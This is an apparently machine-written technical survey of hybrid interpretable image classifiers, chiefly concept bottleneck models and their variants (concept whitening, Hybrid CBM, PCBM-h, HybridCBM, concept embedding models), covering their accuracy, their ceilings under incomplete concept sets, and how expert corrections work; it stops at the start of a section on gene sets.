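# Hybrid models that combine expert concepts with learned features

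## Why expert concepts and learned features are combined

A neural network converts its input, such as an image, into a long list of numbers, called its learned representation, and computes its answer from them. Training adjusts these numbers until the answers come out right, but ordinary training gives no reason to expect any single number to correspond to something a person could name. Designers of hybrid models tie some of the numbers to knowledge that people supply (labelled properties of an image, known groups of genes, a physical equation) and leave the rest free to take whatever values help the prediction. The tied numbers are the expert part of the model, and the others are the free part. The aim is a model that is about as accurate as an unconstrained network and has an inner layer that a specialist can read and correct. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, but similar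 designs exist in biology, and a 2026 language model with 8 billion parameters uses the same approach.

### A network that grades knee X-rays

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4, with 4 being the most severe. They look at the X-ray for bone spurs, a narrowed space between the bones, and unusually dense bone. An ordinary neural network predicts the grade directly from the pixels, so a radiologist who doubts the prediction cannot check whether a bone spur affected it, or correct the network if the apparent spur is a flaw in the image.

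Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a network that allows both, using 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 people. They chose ten of the radiologists' signs as concepts, a concept being a property that people can name and label. They then resized one layer of an image network to ten units, one per concept, and added a penalty to the training whenever a unit departed from the radiologist's label. The finished model has two parts. The concept encoder g maps the image x to predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x), and the task predictor f maps those predictions to the grade, so that

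y = f(g(x)).

The model uses the image only through the ten concept values, so it is called a concept bottleneck model (CBM). The concept labels are needed only during training, because g computes the concept values for a new X-ray.

Koh and colleagues tested whether concepts could be recovered from an ordinary network trained without concept labels. They used linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a concept from the network's internal numbers. On the knee concepts, the probes had an average error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe would not show how to alter the network's internal numbers to change that concept and nothing else.

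Altering a concept is easy in a CBM, because an intervention simply replaces the predicted concept with its true value and recomputes the answer. For example, when the radiologist sets the "bone spur" unit to zero, f runs again and the grade may change. This changes a number inside the model and does not imply anything about the patient's body. Koh and colleagues give the hypothetical case of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling value could still improve the predicted grade.

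Three measures recur in the research, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) describes them all in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Task accuracy is how often, or how closely, a model's final answers match the truth. Concept accuracy is the same measure for its predicted concepts. Intervenability is how much the answers improve as an expert corrects more concepts. It has to be measured separately because a model could predict every concept correctly but hardly use them in its answers. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that tracks a misleading correlation instead of the concept will still score well on concept accuracy if the correlation appears in both the training and test images.

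### What the bottleneck costs

On the knees it cost nothing. The best bottleneck models had an error of 0.418 grade points (root mean square), against 0.441 for a standard network with no concept labels. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simple linear case, in which they compare the excess error of a bottleneck with that of a direct model as the training data grow. With k concepts, d input dimensions, and noise variances σ²_C in the concept labels and σ²_Y in the answers, the ratio of the two is at most

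((k/d)·σ²_Y + σ²_C) / (σ²_Y + σ²_C).

The bottleneck therefore helps most when there are few concepts and their labels are less noisy than the answers. The derivation assumes that the answer depends on the input only through the concepts, which is not true in many applications.

Their other test was bird identification on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has become a standard dataset in this research. It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A single crowdworker, not a birding expert, supplied each label, and the labels are noisy because one person writes "red belly" where another writes "rufous". Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species and kept the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112 attributes in 28 groups, such as wing colour or size. The vote affects how to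 read later results, because it gives every training photograph of a species the same concept labels, even if a branch hides the wing or a juvenile bird looks different from an adult.

Here the bottleneck reduced accuracy. The standard network misclassified 17.5% of the test photographs, and the bottleneck models misclassified between 19.9% and 24.3%, depending on the training regime. The likely cause is the encoder, which gets about 3% of the labels wrong, or between three and four attributes per photograph. A better encoder could narrow the accuracy gap. Missing information in the labels cannot be the cause, because each species has its own profile of 112 attributes and, as Espinosa Zarlenga notes, the true profile describes the species completely.

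### The ceiling set by missing concepts

Another kind of loss does not shrink. Take 100 patients, each with diagnosis A or diagnosis B. In 70 of them the concept values settle the matter. The other 30 all have identical concept values, and 18 of these have A while 12 have B. A predictor that receives only the concepts gets the same input 30 times, and its best policy is to answer A every time, which is right 18 times and wrong 12 times. At most 88 of the 100 answers can be right, however large f is and however much data its designers collect. With an even split of 15 and 15 the ceiling would be 85%; with 29 and 1 it would be 99%. In general,

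ceiling = Σ_c P(c) · max_y P(y | c),

that is, for each combination of concept values c, the share of cases with that combination times the share of its commonest answer, added up.

In information theory, the conditional entropy H(Y|C) describes the same fact. It is the average uncertainty about the answer Y that remains once the concepts C are known. The uncertainty is zero for the 70 clear patients and 0.97 bits for each of the 30 others, so H(Y|C) is 0.29 bits. Whenever H(Y|C) is above zero, some combination of concept values occurs with more than one answer, and no predictor that receives only C can remove the uncertainty.

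Whether a different model could remove it depends on the image. The remaining uncertainty has two components:

H(Y|C) = I(Y;X|C) + H(Y|X,C).

The term I(Y;X|C) is the information the input X could still add about the answer Y once the concepts C are known, and H(Y|X,C) is the uncertainty about Y that remains even with both. If a texture in the X-ray separates the 18 patients from the 12, the whole 0.29 bits belongs to I(Y;X|C), and a model that uses the texture could answer all 100 cases correctly. If only a blood test separates them, no model that works from X-rays can exceed 88% accuracy. A concept set is incomplete when I(Y;X|C) is above zero. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) write that CBMs implicitly assume the opposite, that the answer is independent of the input given the concepts.

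*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on a toy task that can be used to check the arithmetic. Three independent yes-or-no concepts each hold half the time, and the answer is yes when at least two of them hold. If one concept is removed, the other two still determine the answer when they agree, which happens in half the cases. When they disagree, the answer depends on the missing concept and the predictor can only guess, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%. Mahinpei and colleagues report a related score, the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. By the same reasoning, this score should be 0.875, which matches the result for a network they trained on the true values of the two concepts.

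The ceiling applies to a predictor whose input carries no more information than the true concept labels. The outputs of g are graded numbers, which can carry more. Researchers call this extra information "leakage", and it can let a trained CBM exceed the ceiling.

How low the ceiling lies depends on more than the importance of the missing concept. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, derive it exactly for an idealised case, in which all concepts follow a joint normal distribution and the answer is yes when a weighted sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and noise exceeds zero. Write S for the variance of that sum which the known concepts can predict, and N for the variance left over. The best possible accuracy is then

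1/2 + (1/π) · arctan √(S/N).

When S equals N, the formula gives 75%, and a ceiling of 95% requires S to be about 40 times N. Correlation between an unknown concept and the known ones can raise S, because the unknown concept is then partly predictable from them, but it can also lower S. For example, if an unknown sign of severe disease tends to appear when the known signs are weak, the known signs make the disease look milder than it is and predict its severity less well. In 600 simulated datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that CBM accuracy was lowest when correlations opposed one another in this way, while an unconstrained network did equally well whether they opposed or reinforced one another. The formula holds only under the linear and normal assumptions, but the point about correlation plausibly applies more widely.

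The concepts in the knee data are incomplete, as an appendix shows. The original study assessed most of the signs only in people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point, and the dataset records zeros for everyone else. Most X-rays of grades 0 and 1 therefore have the same concept values, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades before training. The finding that the bottleneck does not reduce performance on knees thus applies to a task that they had already adjusted to fit the concepts.

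### Adding a free part

The hybrid answer to an incomplete set is to let f receive something besides the concepts:

y = f(g(x), ψ(x)),

where ψ(x) is a set of learned features with no assigned meaning. In the simplest version the designer widens the concept layer. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, describe it as k supervised dimensions, one per concept, plus γ unsupervised ones, and call the result a Hybrid CBM. (HybridCBM, in one word, is the name of a particular method from 2025.) Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, reach a similar design from the width of the layer: in a plain CBM the number of concepts fixes how many numbers the layer can hold, and a short list of concepts leaves too few.

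Having too few concepts can severely limit a model's accuracy. One task from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues has 256 classes of face photographs and six yes-or-no concepts. Six such concepts have only 64 combinations, so a predictor that receives only these concepts can give at most 64 different answers. If the classes were equally common, it would be right at most a quarter of the time.

Espinosa Zarlenga's later experiments on CUB give a better measure of the gain. He kept 7 of the 28 attribute groups, chosen at random, which left 22 concepts. A plain CBM, whose predictor had trained on the true concept values, identified 47.6% of the birds. A Hybrid CBM with the same 22 concepts and 500 free units identified 73.3%, with almost the same concept accuracy. The free units alone do not account for this result, because the hybrid's training also included an extra term that rewards correct answers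 after all concepts have been corrected. With 500 free units and only 22 concepts, the hybrid could also be relying mostly on the free units, so its higher accuracy shows that the lost information was recovered but not how much the concepts still contribute.

Parisini and colleagues name an alternative to a free part, which is to find the missing concept and add it to the set. That keeps the whole layer readable, but somebody has to notice what is missing and then label it across the training data. Knab and colleagues point out that the set must also stay small enough for people to inspect. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks concept sets are usually incomplete in practice, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. Koh and colleagues are more hopeful about fields such as medicine, where standard signs often define the diagnosis, but their own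 knee data suggest that even there, gaps in recording these signs can leave a set incomplete.

In the literature on interpretable models, "hybrid" can also describe a system in which a gate sends each input either to a readable model, such as a rule list, or to a black box, as in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023). In a hybrid concept model, f receives the expert part and the free part together for every prediction, without a gate.

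The most that a plain CBM could achieve from the concept values alone, calculated above, can serve as a minimum for a hybrid, which also has a free part. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) propose that once an expert has supplied the true values of some concepts, a model should do at least as well as the best classifier that knows only those values. For the 100 patients, a hybrid with all its concepts corrected should get at least 88 right.

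### The question of joint optimisation

The free part has no labels of its own. Only the error on the final answer can shape it, and Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that a layer with added free units needs joint training, in which the concept encoder and the task predictor learn together. The usual objective is a weighted sum,

L_task(f(g(x), ψ(x)), y) + λ · L_concept(g(x), c),

where L_task penalises wrong answers, L_concept penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets the balance between them. The sum contains a term for task accuracy and a term for concept accuracy. It contains none for intervenability, and none that stops ψ from duplicating what the concepts already hold. When g, ψ and f all learn from this sum at once, can the model match the task accuracy of an unconstrained network while its concept units predict the expert labels as well as an encoder trained for that purpose alone, and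 while its answers still improve, at least to the level that the true concepts by themselves would support, when a person corrects them?

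## Four ways to place labelled concepts among free features

Widening the concept layer is the simplest way to give a model free features. Four designs from 2020 to 2022 put those features in different places, and later methods still borrow from them. A designer can rotate an existing layer until a few of its axes follow named concepts, set free units beside the concept units, add a separate correction to the output of a readable predictor, or store the extra information inside the concepts themselves. The choice determines which numbers the labels constrain and what a person can later read, remove or correct. In the formulas below, h(x) is the list of numbers that a network computes from an image x at the layer where the concepts are introduced.

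### Rotating a layer to fit the concepts

A network that recognises scenes may well encode whether a picture contains a bed, but it usually spreads this information over many units, none of which responds only to beds. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) proposes a module that gathers this information onto one axis. The module replaces batch normalisation, a standard component that shifts and rescales each unit to have mean zero and variance one across a batch of images.

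The module first whitens the layer:

u = W(h(x) − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹,

where μ is the average of h(x) over the images and Σ is its covariance matrix. After whitening, every unit has variance one and no two units correlate. If each image is a point in space, this step turns an elongated cloud of points into a round one. A round cloud stays round however one turns it, so whitening leaves the direction of the axes open, and the module uses this freedom to fit the concepts. It looks for the rotation Q that solves

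maximise Σⱼ (average of qⱼᵀu over the example images of concept j), subject to QᵀQ = I,

where qⱼ, the j-th column of Q, is the axis for concept j. With k concepts and d units, k axes get a name. The other d − k axes have no assignment and need only stay perpendicular to the named ones and to one another.

The concept examples can come from a different dataset than the task. Chen and colleagues trained a network to recognise scenes in Places365 and cut their concept examples out of MS COCO, a collection of photographs in which people had marked 80 kinds of object. Training alternates between learning to recognise scenes for 20 batches while Q stays fixed, and moving Q one step towards better alignment while everything else stays fixed. The concept examples therefore only select the directions along which a person reads the features, without changing the features themselves.

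A rotation discards no information, which helps to explain why accuracy barely changed. Chen and colleagues put the module into four pretrained networks and trained each for one more pass over the data. The largest loss was 0.6 percentage points, from 54.5% to 53.9% in ResNet18, and two networks gained 0.2 points. However, each run named only three concepts, and the layers of a ResNet18 have between 64 and 512 channels. The result shows that a network can keep nearly all its accuracy when three axes are assigned to concepts, but not what would happen if most of them were.

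A more obvious method is to keep the ordinary layer and add a loss that trains chosen units to detect the concepts, much as a CBM does. Chen and colleagues tried this for comparison, with seven concepts. They measured how similar in direction the representations of different concepts were, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The average was about 0.74 in both a standard network and the network with the extra loss, but 0.05 with whitening. A unit can thus learn to detect beds while the layer as a whole still represents beds and airplanes in much the same way, and measuring concept accuracy would not reveal this similarity.

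An axis's label is accurate only to the extent that the layer can represent the concept. When the module was in the network's second layer, the images furthest along the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and the axis for beds responded to warm colours. Chen and colleagues present this as a way to discover what early layers compute, but it can mislead someone who relies on the label. Placing the module deeper does not entirely solve the problem. In deeper layers, a photograph of a sunset moved up the "airplane" axis, and they suggest this may be because the network uses sky to detect airplanes.

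In that example, whitening forces the axes for airplanes and sky to be uncorrelated, even though the two often appear together in photographs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too strict and suggest giving each group of related concepts several axes that may correlate with one another. Whitening also removes only linear correlation, so a free axis can still depend on a concept in a nonlinear way, and it can hold whatever part of the concept the named axis misses.

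The later layers don't have to use a named axis. To check whether they do, Chen and colleagues shuffled an axis's values among the test images and divided the resulting loss by the original loss. A ratio near 1 means the axis did not matter. The "airplane" axis mattered for recognising airfields but not bedrooms, as one would hope.

Two later papers explain why concept whitening did not become a standard hybrid model. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that it lacks a bottleneck, because the unassigned axes also feed into the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it offers no clear way to intervene. This may be because the objective pushes examples of a concept as far along the axis as possible without fixing a value that means "present", so an expert who can see a bed has no set value to enter for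 that concept.

### Free units beside the concept units

A Hybrid CBM avoids that problem because its concept units learn from yes-or-no labels and an expert can set them to 0 or 1. The same layer also contains free units, and a single linear layer computes the answer from both kinds. In their comparison, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used 15 free units per concept, so the model had 112 concept units and 1,680 free units for the birds in CUB, and six concept units and 90 free units for the face photographs. These models were about as accurate as networks without concepts, but their answers hardly changed when someone corrected the concepts.

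A more elaborate version appears in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*. Sawada and Nakamura took their free units from the self-explaining neural network, an earlier design whose answer is a weighted sum of learned features, with weights that the network computes afresh for every image. Their combined model has the form

y = θ(x)ᵀc(x), where c(x) = [labelled concepts, free concepts],

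and its training objective has four terms:

L_task + λ·L_concept + α·L_dis + β·L_θ.

The first two terms are the usual task and concept losses. L_dis trains a small extra network to predict whether a set of free units and a representation h(x) come from the same image, which pushes the free units to keep information specific to that image. The original design reconstructed the whole image instead, but this took too much computation for large images. L_θ keeps the weights θ(x) stable under small changes, so near any image the model behaves like an ordinary weighted sum. On CUB, an activation rule also sets half of the free units to zero for each image.

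With 112 labelled and 144 free units, the model misclassified 17.7% of the CUB photographs, compared with 19.9% for a plain CBM. This is close to the 17.5% that Koh and colleagues reported for a standard network. With only 16 free units, the error was 18.3%. The concept predictions also improved slightly, with an average error of 0.028 instead of 0.031.

Since the CUB attributes already describe each species completely, the free units cannot have supplied a missing concept. More plausibly, they compensate for the encoder's mistakes. If the unit for wing colour is wrong, other features of the photograph still indicate the right species. But the comparison also changes the weights θ(x), which come from the image through three layers of their own, so unlabelled information can reach the answer without passing through any free unit. The reported figures do not separate the effect of these weights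 from that of the free units.

Sawada and Nakamura then held the layer at 112 units and replaced labelled concepts with free ones, a few at a time. The accuracy of their hybrid changed only slightly, while a plain CBM that lost the same concepts became much less accurate. They also measured how well the best-matching unit tracked each original concept. This measure fell about as fast in the hybrid as in the plain CBM, so the free units did not learn the concepts they replaced. Instead, they encoded other information that served the task about as well. Accuracy alone therefore does not measure how much of the layer remains readable.

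Their experiment on driving scenes gave similar results at a smaller scale. The dataset, BDD-OIA, pairs video frames with four possible actions (forward, stop, left, right) and 21 concepts, such as a green traffic light. The model had nine free units. Its average F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number up to 1, rose from 0.610 to 0.658 for the actions. For the concepts, it rose only from 0.292 to 0.342, which is low for units that a person should be able to trust. Heat maps showed that the free units responded to mixtures of objects. One responded to a traffic sign, the signals and the cars ahead together. Sawada and Nakamura describe separating such mixtures as an open problem.

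HybridCBM, the 2025 method, tries to solve this by putting the learned features into words. *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* (Liu, Zhang and Gu) builds on CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same vector space, so that a photograph of a warbler is near a phrase that describes it. HybridCBM has two banks of concept vectors. For the fixed bank, the language model GPT-3.5 wrote 500 descriptions of each class, and CLIP's text encoder turned a selection of them into vectors. The learned bank starts as random vectors, which training adjusts. Each concept's score is the length of the image vector's projection onto the concept vector, and a sparse linear layer computes the answer from the scores of both banks. The supplied knowledge comes from the language model's descriptions, and nobody labels the images with concepts.

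Three extra losses shape the learned bank. The first ties each vector to a class by pulling it towards the images of that class, pushing it away from the images of other classes, and holding its similarity to the class name near 0.85. The second keeps the vectors of a class perpendicular to one another and to the fixed bank, so that they do not duplicate the fixed bank. The third pulls the learned bank as a whole towards the region that the text vectors occupy. After training, a translator turns each learned vector into a phrase. The translator has the architecture of the language model GPT-2, and Liu and colleagues trained it from scratch on about 1.7 million texts to recover a text from its CLIP vector.

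To test the phrases, Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o, a model that accepts both images and text, a bird photograph and the five concepts that contributed most to the answer, and had it judge whether each concept had any relation to the picture. Without the extra losses, practically none of the learned concepts passed. With all three, 46.2% did, close to the 48.5% for the fixed descriptions. Making the concepts readable hardly changed accuracy, which was 84.60% without the extra losses and 84.54% with them. Training for accuracy alone therefore does almost nothing to make the vectors readable.

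The test is lenient, since any relation to the picture counts, yet more than half of the phrases in each bank fail it. Some phrases also cannot describe what the model detects. The learned concepts for one bird include "yellowish throat" but also "lays 3-5 eggs", which a photograph cannot show. The translator finds a text whose vector lies near the learned one, and that text need not name the visual feature that the learned vector responds to. The pull towards the class name adds to the problem, because a vector that means little more than "Laysan albatross" restates the answer without giving a reason for it.

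Accuracy rose steadily with the share of learned vectors. Averaged over ten datasets, with ten concepts per class, it went from 84.3% when all the vectors were fixed to 87.1% when all were learned, which matches a linear classifier on CLIP's image features. Optimising for accuracy alone would therefore remove the expert concepts entirely. The supplement to *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that the share of phrases that fit the image peaked at an even split on the full CUB data and fell to 39.0% when all the vectors were learned. It attributes the drop to the translator, which probably works less well when few fixed concepts guide the learned ones.

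Dividing the concepts into fixed and learned banks also restricts information less than it seems to. On CUB, HybridCBM has ten concepts for each of 200 species and fixes half of them, which gives 1,000 fixed text vectors in a 768-dimensional space. If those vectors span the space, their scores determine the whole image vector, and the expert half of the model is no bottleneck. On datasets with few classes, there are too few fixed vectors to span the space, so the expert half does limit information. The fixed descriptions may still help when data are scarce. With one training image per class, HybridCBM averaged 58.6% over 11 datasets and the linear classifier 52.3%, while with the full training sets the two were equal. But the learned vectors are also initialized using the class names, so it is hard to tell which bank produced the gain.

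### A correction added to a readable predictor

In all the models above, the concepts and the free features share a layer and a predictor. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separate them and fit one after the other. They begin with a network that somebody has already trained, and leave it unchanged. For each concept they collect 50 images that show it and 50 that do not, fit a linear boundary between the two sets in the space of h(x), and take the vector vᵢ perpendicular to that boundary. The concept's score is then

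sᵢ(x) = ⟨h(x), vᵢ⟩ / ‖vᵢ‖²,

which measures how far the image lies in the concept's direction. The example images can come from another dataset, and where no examples exist, CLIP's vector for the concept's name can serve as vᵢ.

A sparse linear predictor f learns to give the answer from these scores alone. This is the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, or PCBM. The hybrid version, PCBM-h, freezes f and fits a second linear predictor r to whatever error remains:

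y = f(s(x)) + r(h(x)).

The free part, r, can use the entire representation. Because f never changes after the first step, its weights are the same as the PCBM's, and removing r shows how well the model performs with the concepts alone.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested both versions on six tasks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object. The COCO-Stuff task is to detect 20 objects that often appear in a typical setting. HAM10000 and ISIC contain images of skin lesions, some malignant. The researchers used 170 visual concepts for the CIFAR tasks, 112 for CUB and eight for the skin lesions. For the lesions, the score is the chance that the model ranks a malignant case above a benign one.

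| Task (measure) | Original model | PCBM | PCBM-h |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff (mean average precision) | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB (accuracy) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (ranking score) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (ranking score) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

They write that the PCBM is comparable to the original everywhere except on CIFAR-100. The table supports this for three tasks at most, since the PCBM loses 11 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 8 on ISIC. PCBM-h recovers most of each loss. (Its CUB figures are not comparable with those of Koh and colleagues, because the original network was much weaker.)

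Some of that recovery follows from the algebra. The scores s(x) are linear in h(x), and both f and r are linear. If A holds the weights of f, V the scaled concept vectors and B the weights of r, then, leaving constants aside,

f(s(x)) + r(h(x)) = (AV + B)·h(x).

PCBM-h as a whole is a linear classifier on h(x). In four of the six tasks, so is the "original model", which Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted on top of a pretrained network. If such a classifier has weights M, PCBM-h can reproduce it by setting B = M − AV in r, even when the concepts are meaningless. The accuracy of PCBM-h is therefore no evidence that its concepts are good. The accuracy of the PCBM alone is better evidence. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.520 to 0.600 when Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced the 170 visual concepts with a richer set of 527 text descriptions.

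The readable weights can also mislead, because r can cancel them. Suppose f gives the concept "dog" a weight of +2 for the class "table" and r has a weight of −2 in the same direction. A reader of f would conclude that dogs count as evidence for tables, although the full model ignores them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's net effect can differ from its weight in f. They also found that, on the CIFAR tasks, r changed answers mostly where the PCBM had low confidence and was probably wrong, and they conclude that r corrects mistakes. On CIFAR-100, r still changes the answer for at least 16% of images, since it raises accuracy by 16 points. They expect r to dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

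Model editing provides a better test of whether the readable part still matters. An intervention in a CBM corrects one concept for one image, whereas an edit here changes a weight in f, which affects every image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ten situations in which a class appears with a misleading concept during training. In one, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but the test photographs of tables had none. They set the weight of "dog" for "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights to compensate. Average accuracy on the affected classes rose from 65.6% to 75.0% for the PCBM and from 65.7% to 71.3% for PCBM-h. Retraining on images from the test setting, which they treat as an upper limit, brought both to about 86%. They think PCBM-h gained less because r still holds information about dogs, which editing f does not remove.

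In that experiment, the editor knew which concept was misleading. A user study tested editing without this knowledge. Thirty volunteers, all machine-learning researchers or practitioners, each worked through nine situations. In each one, they saw the task's five classes and the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class, then chose which concepts to delete. They did not know what was wrong with the training data or how accurate the model was. On average, they removed between three and four concepts in 34 seconds. The table gives the accuracy on the affected class.

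| Model | Before editing | Random deletion | Volunteers' deletion | Best deletion found with test data | Retraining on the test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 0.620 | 0.604 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.824 |
| PCBM-h | 0.642 | 0.622 | 0.736 | 0.766 | 0.856 |

Every volunteer improved the models on average over the nine situations, and eight of the 30 did so in all nine. Random deletion made both models slightly worse, so the volunteers' judgement accounts for the gain. The free part reduced the gain only slightly here, with PCBM-h improving by 9.4 points and the PCBM by 9.9. One possible reason is that the text descriptions used as concepts in the user study were a richer set than the visual examples in the earlier experiment, and left less for r to pick up. Chance differences are also large with nine situations and 50 test images per class. The study shows that people can improve a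 hybrid model by editing its readable part, at least for everyday objects such as keyboards and beds. It does not show whether dermatologists could do the same with eight signs of melanoma.

Later researchers adopted the residual predictor but disputed that it was interpretable. Liu and colleagues list PCBM-h as not interpretable, alongside the linear classifier, and write that it recovers accuracy by giving up interpretability. They describe a successor, Res-CBM, which limits the residual to a set of vectors and steers them towards entries in a list of candidate concepts, so that it can learn nothing outside the list. In their comparison on CIFAR-100, PCBM-h was still the most accurate concept model, with 69.9% against 68.4% for HybridCBM and 67.9% for Res-CBM.

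### Two vectors for each concept

The concept embedding model (CEM) has no separate free part. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give each concept more room instead. From h(x), the model computes two vectors of m numbers for concept i, one for the case that the concept is present, eᵢ⁺, and one for the case that it is absent, eᵢ⁻. A scoring function that all concepts share takes both vectors and outputs the probability pᵢ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the two:

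eᵢ = pᵢ·eᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)·eᵢ⁻.

The model joins the k mixed vectors into one list of k·m numbers, and a linear layer computes the answer from that list. All parts train together on a weighted sum of task and concept losses, as in a joint CBM.

Suppose the model gives "white wings" a probability of 0.1 and an expert can see that the wings are white. The expert sets pᵢ to 1, and the vector for "present" replaces a mixture made mostly of the vector for "absent". With m = 16, the setting for CUB, this correction can change 16 of the 1,792 numbers used to compute the answer, compared with one in the Hybrid CBM of equal size.

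To make the answer depend on such corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also make them at random during training, a technique they call RandInt. For each training image, each concept has a 25% chance of having pᵢ replaced by its true label, which on CUB means about 28 of the 112 concepts at a time. When the label is "present", the vector for "absent" gets a weight of zero, so the error on the final answer can adjust only the vector that matches the label. In tests on CUB, a higher chance of correction slightly reduced accuracy without an expert and improved it with one, and the benefit levelled off at around 25%. RandInt did not help the plain or Hybrid CBMs respond to corrections.

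The concept labels act only on pᵢ. The content of both vectors stays free and depends on the image. If an expert sets pᵢ = 1 for two birds with white wings, their vectors for "white wings present" can still differ in all 16 numbers, and the predictor can use the difference. Information from the image that no label describes still reaches the answer, even after an expert has corrected every concept.

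This extra room makes CEM about as accurate as networks without concepts, or more accurate. On the face photographs, it beat such a network by 5 points. The largest advantage over plain CBMs, up to 45 points for both CEM and the Hybrid CBM, came on Dot, an artificial task that shows where such gaps come from. Each example has two random arrows in a plane. Two arrows count as pointing the same way if they are within 90 degrees of each other. The two concepts record whether each arrow points the same way as its own fixed reference arrow, and the task is to decide whether the two random arrows point the same way as each other.

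Because the references are opposite, the concepts show only which side of a dividing line each arrow is on. Two random arrows are within 90 degrees of each other three times out of four if they are on the same side, and one time out of four if they are on opposite sides. The best possible accuracy from the true concepts is therefore 75%. Reaching it requires the rule "yes if exactly one of the two concepts holds", which no linear predictor can express. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used linear predictors throughout. At best, a linear rule gets three of the four combinations of concept values right and one wrong, for an accuracy of (3 × 75% + 25%) / 4 = 62.5%. A good part of the 45-point gap is therefore due to the linear predictor, and a plain CBM with a more flexible one would have narrowed the gap without any free information.

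To compare what the two hybrids had learned, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CEM and a Hybrid CBM on CUB with a random 28 of the 112 concepts, giving both models 448 numbers in the concept layer. They then fitted simple linear classifiers to predict the other 84 concepts from those numbers. The classifiers averaged 94.33% accuracy with the CEM's layer and 91.83% with the Hybrid CBM's. At most one attribute in each of the 28 groups normally applies to a bird, so answering "absent" every time would already be right in about 75% of cases. This makes the difference between the models larger than it looks. The error rate was 5.7% with the CEM's layer, nearly a third lower than the 8.2% with the Hybrid CBM's.

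Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that the CEM's layer is considerably more interpretable, but the result could have another explanation. In this version of CUB, all birds of a species share the same concept labels, so a layer that identifies the species well will also predict the 84 missing attributes well, whether or not it represents any of them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of a bird's "white wings" vector were mostly birds of the same kind, which suggests that the vectors do identify species. The result can therefore mean both that the vectors contain useful information about birds and that a vector called "white wings" contains a lot of information about other things, which is a form of leakage.

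Their other evidence for readability is an alignment score, which groups images by their representation of a concept and checks whether each group shares the same label for it. CEM scored as well as plain CBMs or better, and the Hybrid CBM scored up to 25% lower than CEM. But for the Hybrid CBM they counted all the free units as part of every concept's representation, reasoning that the concepts share them. Free units are meant to hold information unrelated to the concept, and whenever they do, a score computed this way will be low. It measures how mixed the whole layer is, and the individual concept units may still be as faithful as those of a plain CBM.

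*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, a later paper with the same first author, treats the image-dependent content of such vectors as a weakness because it can prevent corrections from helping on unfamiliar images.

### Where the unlabelled information sits

Deleting the free part leaves a complete model only in PCBM-h, where the remaining part was fitted to work alone. In the Hybrid CBM, Sawada and Nakamura's model, and HybridCBM, the predictor learned its weights with the free features present, so blanking them gives it inputs unlike those it was trained on. CEM has no separate free part to delete because the same numbers carry both labelled and unlabelled information.

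| Design | What the supplied knowledge determines | Where the unlabelled information sits |
|---|---|---|
| Concept whitening | The direction of k axes in a layer | In the other d − k axes of the same layer |
| Hybrid CBM | The values of k concept units | In γ free units beside them |
| Sawada and Nakamura's model | The values of k concept units | In the free units, and in the weights θ(x) that the model computes for each image |
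| HybridCBM | A bank of fixed text vectors | In a bank of learned vectors, to which a translator gives names after training |
| PCBM-h | The concept vectors, and through them a readable predictor that training fits first | In a second predictor r, which uses the whole representation |
| CEM | The probability pᵢ that mixes each concept's two vectors | Inside the concept vectors themselves |

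## Expert knowledge built in as structure: gene sets, equations and concept graphs

The designs in the previous section learn each concept from examples or descriptions of it, but in much of science there are no such examples. Nobody can look at a tumour and record how active its cell-cycle pathway is, although biologists have lists of the genes in that pathway. Physicists know the equation for a swinging pendulum, but no label on a recording separates the effect of gravity from that of friction. Designers can build this knowledge into a network as structure, either by restricting which units may connect or by making a formula part of the calculation. Structure constrains what a unit can depend on or how it affects the output, but it does not directly constrain the unit's value as a label would, so the unit can behave in ways that its name does not suggest.

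### Gene sets as wiring

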